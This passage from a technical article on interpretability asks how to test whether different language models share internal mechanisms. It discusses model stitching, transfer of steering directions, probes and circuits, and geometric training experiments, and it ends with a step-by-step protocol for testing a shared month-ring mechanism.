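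The position of a mechanism can differ greatly between model families. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B on 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts. For a concept such as the "for" loop, Wilam collected the MLP outputs that were active in every prompt containing one. Outputs that were also active when the word "for" appeared in a comment or quoted text didn't count as specific to the concept.

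Ranking concepts by their share of specific outputs gave largely similar results in the two models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But in both languages, this share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. The exact gap may partly depend on the method, which applied one activation threshold to both models even though their activations may differ in scale. Still, a researcher who knows the right layer in one model can't assume the same layer will work in another, and has to locate the mechanism again or learn a mapping between the two models' circuits.

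## Testing sameness by intervening on models

Researchers who find what looks like the same mechanism in two models still have to show that it is the same. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence, the most important of which is functional, meaning that removing the matching heads should change behaviour in similar ways in both models.

Trott tested the framework on heads that attend to the previous token, in four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and nine random seeds each. Different seeds of the same model developed these heads at nearly the same point in training, and larger models developed them earlier and faster. Researchers can use this pattern to make predictions about other models. But Trott measured only where the heads attend, and researchers would have to intervene on the heads to find out what they do.

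Some interventions are stricter tests than others. The least strict test makes the same change in both models and compares the effects. A stricter test takes a direction from one model and uses it in the other, through a map fitted on unrelated text. The strictest test uses a circuit found in one model to predict the circuit in the other.

### The same change in both models

Suppose two models each represent the months as a ring, and a researcher moves August to September's position in both. If both models then answer "six months after August" with March instead of February, both read the month from the ring. As with the weekday ring, this doesn't show that they add the six months by rotating around it.

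An intervention can distinguish two algorithms only if they would produce different results under it. This is the case when Feucht and colleagues copy activations from month questions into addition problems.

The size of the effect also matters. Removing the number shapes harmed addition much more in GPT-J than in Llama. Both models would pass a yes-or-no test of whether removal harms addition, but GPT-J clearly depends on the shapes more.

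### Stitching two models together

In model stitching, the early layers of one model process a text, a simple map converts the residual stream, and the later layers of another model finish the prediction. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used maps of the form

h_B ≈ h_A·P + b

where h_A and h_B are the two models' vectors for the same token. They fitted P and b on general web text, in both directions at once, with a penalty that pushes the two maps to undo each other. The fitting minimised the error in the vectors and ignored the models' predictions. The table shows the resulting prediction loss, where lower is better:

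| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

GPT-2 medium's later layers, given vectors from GPT-2 small, predict text about as well as GPT-2 small does. Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models' performance as close to the originals', which seems generous for Gemma. The stitched model's loss is 3.28, compared with 2.36 for Gemma 2 9B, so it typically gives the correct token only about 40% of the probability that Gemma 2 9B does.

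A low loss shows that the second model can use the converted vectors in general. To test a particular concept, researchers can transfer a steering direction, a vector that changes a model's behaviour when they add it to the activations. Chen and colleagues found directions that make one Gemma model answer in another European language, then mapped them into the other Gemma model. They tested the mapped directions on 163 prompts that didn't mention the language. These worked on average, but the results split into two groups. For some languages, the mapped directions did about as well as the target model's own, and for others they hardly worked. Directions for more common languages tended to transfer better.

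Individual features also transferred unevenly. Features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, mostly transferred fairly well, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. One feature in GPT-2 small, which makes a later head inactive, kept this role in GPT-2 medium but also made attention more active there. So a feature that plays its expected role in a second model may also play other roles there.

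All the stitched pairs come from the same family and share a tokenizer, so they are a fairly easy case.

### Steering directions and probes need different maps

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that steering directions and probes transfer by different rules. If M maps model A's vectors to model B's and N maps them back, then

steering direction in B = M·(steering direction in A)

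probe in B = Nᵀ·(probe in A)

For example, suppose B represents the same two quantities as A but stretches the first by a factor of 4, so that (x, y) in A becomes (4x, y) in B. A steering direction that adds 1 to both quantities is (1, 1) in A and (4, 1) in B. A probe that reads x + y has weights (1, 1) in A and (0.25, 1) in B, where the 0.25 undoes the stretching. Steering directions and probe weights transform in the same way if the map is a rotation, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose.

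The map must not be fitted on the concept under test. Otherwise it could learn to connect two unrelated directions that happen to respond to the same texts. Murphy and Brostow used a rotation to steer one model with another model's word directions. No test word shared a stem with a word used for fitting, so fitting on "walking" could not improve the result for "walked". They compared the result with a random direction and with a rotation fitted on mismatched words.

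*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) proposes an even stricter design for models from different families. It averages a behaviour's direction over several source models in a shared coordinate system. It then reconstructs the direction in a new model from that model's activations on anchor inputs, without using any examples of the behaviour. If the direction works, it can't be because the researchers fitted it to examples of the behaviour from the new model.

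### Predicting one model's circuit from another's

A transferred direction shows that two models represent a concept in corresponding ways, but not that they process it with corresponding components. To test components directly, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, scored each attention head and MLP in a small model by its importance to a task, then learned a matrix W that converts these scores into scores for a larger model. From Llama-3 1B to 3B, W converts scores for 528 components into scores for 700.

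To train W, they ran the larger model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one. The converted score of each component *j* sets a value mⱼ between 0 and 1, which determines how much of its clean activation the component gets back:

activation = mⱼ·clean + (1 − mⱼ)·corrupted

The training objective is

loss = KL(clean output ‖ output with mixed activations) + λ·(average of all mⱼ)

KL measures how far the second output distribution is from the first, so this term rewards restoring the model's normal answer. The second term keeps the circuit small, since restoring every component would trivially recover that answer.

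Shao and colleagues used six tasks, including IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. In the strictest test, they trained W on five tasks and predicted the circuit for the sixth. They measured how much of the larger model's performance the predicted circuit recovers, averaged over circuit sizes. An untrained W scores about 0.25. The table compares the predictions with circuits found directly in the larger model:

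| Models | Found directly | Predicted for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B to 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3 1B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3 3B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 |

For three pairs of GPT-2 models, the predicted circuits scored between 0.21 and 0.36, while circuits found directly scored 0.45 to 0.47.

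The method beats the direct search only from Llama-3 1B to 3B, where the direct search scored 0.26 on addition and 0.25 on subtraction, no better than an untrained W. On the other four tasks, the predicted circuits averaged 0.41 and the direct ones 0.44. Across the Llama models, the direct search averaged 0.31 in the 1B model, 0.38 in the 3B and 0.73 in the 8B. These scores don't support Shao and colleagues' suggestion that direct searches give cleaner results in smaller models.

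Some real correspondence seems to transfer. On multiple-choice questions, shuffling the small model's scores lowered the prediction score from 0.48 to 0.27, and matching components by depth alone gave 0.25. But on the easier of two sets of science questions, shuffling lowered it only from 0.47 to 0.40. W may partly be learning which components of the larger model are useful for every task. Feeding W the small model's scores for the wrong task would show how much of the prediction is specific to the task.

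Some evidence also comes from image recognition. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues trained one dictionary of features across the layers of two vision models. For each pair of models, a few hundred features used by both circuits gave 89% to 98% of each full circuit's accuracy. Hundreds of other shared features were part of only one model's circuit. Learning the features from both models together makes agreement easier to find, so it is more impressive that Thasarathan and colleagues also moved the ability to recognise a class from one model to the other without training the second model.

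### Training a model towards an ideal shape

Todd and colleagues tested the role of geometry differently, by training Llama-3.1-8B to make its circles more regular and checking whether its answers improved. For month questions, they added a small trainable adapter to the MLP in layer 4 and kept the original weights fixed. The training objective did not include the right answer. It was computed only at layer 18, on the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 for the starting month and the offset. One term pulled the average position for each value towards its ideal place on the circle, and a second controlled how widely individual prompts spread around that average.

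They trained on questions where the month number and the offset sum to at most 24, and tested on sums up to 96. For line breaking, they did the same with the character-count helix in layer 5. The table also shows ordinary fine-tuning, which trains on the right answers, and several controls:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Month accuracy | Average line-break error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.3% | 13.5 characters |
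| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.9% | 4.6 |
| Trained towards the ideal shape | 73.3% | 7.3 |
| Ideal shape in random directions | 28.4% | 10.6 |
| Evenly spaced line as the target | 60.5% | 8.4 |
| Model's own shape, enlarged, as the target | 61.9% | 9.0 |
| Sharpened shape copied into the original model | 37.3% | 12.9 |

The small lead over ordinary fine-tuning on months is weak evidence of an advantage, because these are the best results from many settings. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings using sums from 25 to 36, both methods averaged 62.8%.

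The directions clearly matter. Training towards the same shape in random directions made month accuracy worse, and assigning the values to the wrong places on the right circles reduced it to 10.2%. The exact shape matters less, since a straight line gave about 24 of the 37 points gained on months, and training a probe's reading of the character count towards the true value gave about 90% of the improvement in line breaking.

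Copying the sharpened circles into the original model barely helped, so the better circles alone don't explain the better answers. To find what else had changed, Todd and colleagues identified the 16 directions in which the original and trained models differed most at layer 18. Copying only these raised month accuracy to 68.9%. Replacing each prompt's values in these directions with the average for all prompts with the same sum kept most of the gain (60.5%), but using the average for prompts with the same offset did not (22.2%). Training the circles for the two inputs had therefore also given the model a clearer representation of their sum outside those circles. The circles may have been copied too late to help much, since the sum is already present at layer 18.

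The line-breaking results show even more clearly that a better geometric fit does not always mean better performance. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the error most but barely improved the activations' fit to a helix (R² rose from 0.69 to 0.73). Training towards the helix raised R² to 0.93 but left larger errors than ordinary fine-tuning did.

These experiments support the claim that Llama's circles are connected to the computation, but not the claim that their shape limits its accuracy. Training Gemma to sharpen its number circles would be a useful comparison, because Juan and colleagues could rarely change Gemma's answers by editing them. If the circles play no part in Gemma's arithmetic, this training should improve its accuracy no more than training random directions would.

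### When several explanations fit

Even a successful intervention may not single out one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute it from simpler steps, such as

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

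(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The network was small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and the neurons in each could be consistently read as logic gates in an average of 536 ways. They also searched the network for places where each of two candidate algorithms could be located. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly under interventions, in 159 different ways in total.

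Larger networks had more explanations, although networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer. Language models learn many tasks, so the problem may be less severe for them, but Méloux and colleagues argue that someone has to show this. They also doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would solve the problem, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a quite different explanation.

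Finding the same algorithm in two models isn't enough to show that they share a mechanism. If a rival algorithm fits both models equally well, or fits only one of them, the first result provides little evidence either way.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general objection. Methods such as DAS use a rotation to find where a network holds an algorithm's variables. The paper proves that if any reversible function can replace the rotation, however complicated, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that solves the task. The proof mainly assumes that no layer loses information about the input. Each input then has its own activation vector, so a sufficiently complicated function can identify the input, work out the value the algorithm needs, even if the network never does, and select a vector that produces the required output.

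Intervention tests can wrongly suggest that a model implements an algorithm when the map between the model's activations and the algorithm's variables is too flexible. One experiment compared Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters to a simple algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI). With a flexible nonlinear map, interventions gave the predicted answer 100% of the time in models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

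There are three good replies, and Sutter and colleagues' own experiments support each of them:

- **Restrict the map.** With a linear map, the fit in the 410-million-parameter model improved during training roughly as the model learned the task. But a linear map can miss a variable that the model encodes nonlinearly, and it sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it can also do some of the work.
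- **Test on new kinds of input.** The flexible map worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the test names were all new. A random split of the prompts can therefore be too easy a test.
- **Compare with untrained networks.** If a map finds the algorithm equally well in random weights, its success in the trained model is not evidence that the model learned it.

The same trade-off appears when mapping circuits between models. Shao and colleagues replaced their linear W with a small neural network. This raised the average score from 0.38 to 0.50 on tasks used for training but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 on new tasks.

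Méloux and colleagues also consider a more pragmatic reply, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control a model. That may be enough for steering, but it isn't enough to show that two models work in the same way, because two different mechanisms can both be easy to control.

### A protocol for a shared ring mechanism

Suppose a researcher claims that models A and B both answer month questions by rotating a month ring. The main rival is that they add ordinary numbers and convert the sum to a month. Before starting, the researcher fixes the layers, the size of the subspaces and the thresholds for success, using prompts that play no part in the tests. The claim then has to survive these steps:

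| Step | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask both models month questions | Both answer well, including across the end of the year | Either model does no better than guessing |
| 2. Find the ring's plane with half the prompts and check it on the rest | The months are in order in both models | Shuffled month labels fit as well |
| 3. Turn the starting month by 60° in each model | "Three months after April" changes from July to September | The answer stays the same, or turning a random plane has the same effect |
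| 4. Copy the intermediate state from "six months after August" into an addition problem | The model does not give 14 | The model gives 14 |
| 5. Swap intermediate states between "two months after January" and "six months after September" | Both answers remain March, and later layers can't tell the states apart | The states still carry the different sums, 3 and 15, and the answer depends on them |
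| 6. Map A's ring into B, with a linear map fitted on text without months, and turn it there | B's answer moves by the expected number of months | A map fitted on mismatched texts, or a ring from an untrained copy of A, works as well |
| 7. Use A's circuit to predict B's, with a mapping learned from other tasks | The predicted components recover most of B's performance | A's circuit for an unrelated task predicts B's month circuit equally well |

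The claim would fail at step 4 for Llama-3.1-8B. Passing that step would still be weak evidence for rotation, since the copied state might not work in an addition problem for reasons other than rotation. The researcher should first show that copying between two addition problems works at the same layer.

Step 6 needs a similar check. If the mapped ring has no effect in B, the map may be poor even though the mechanism is the same. Mapping a direction known to work in both models, such as one for the language of the answer, would show whether the map is good enough for the ring's failure to be evidence that the mechanisms differ.

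As with similarity scores, two copies of A trained from different random seeds give a realistic upper limit for each step. A failure at step 7 would refute only the claim that the two models use corresponding components. The models could still rotate the ring the same way with heads and MLPs that the mapping doesn't connect.
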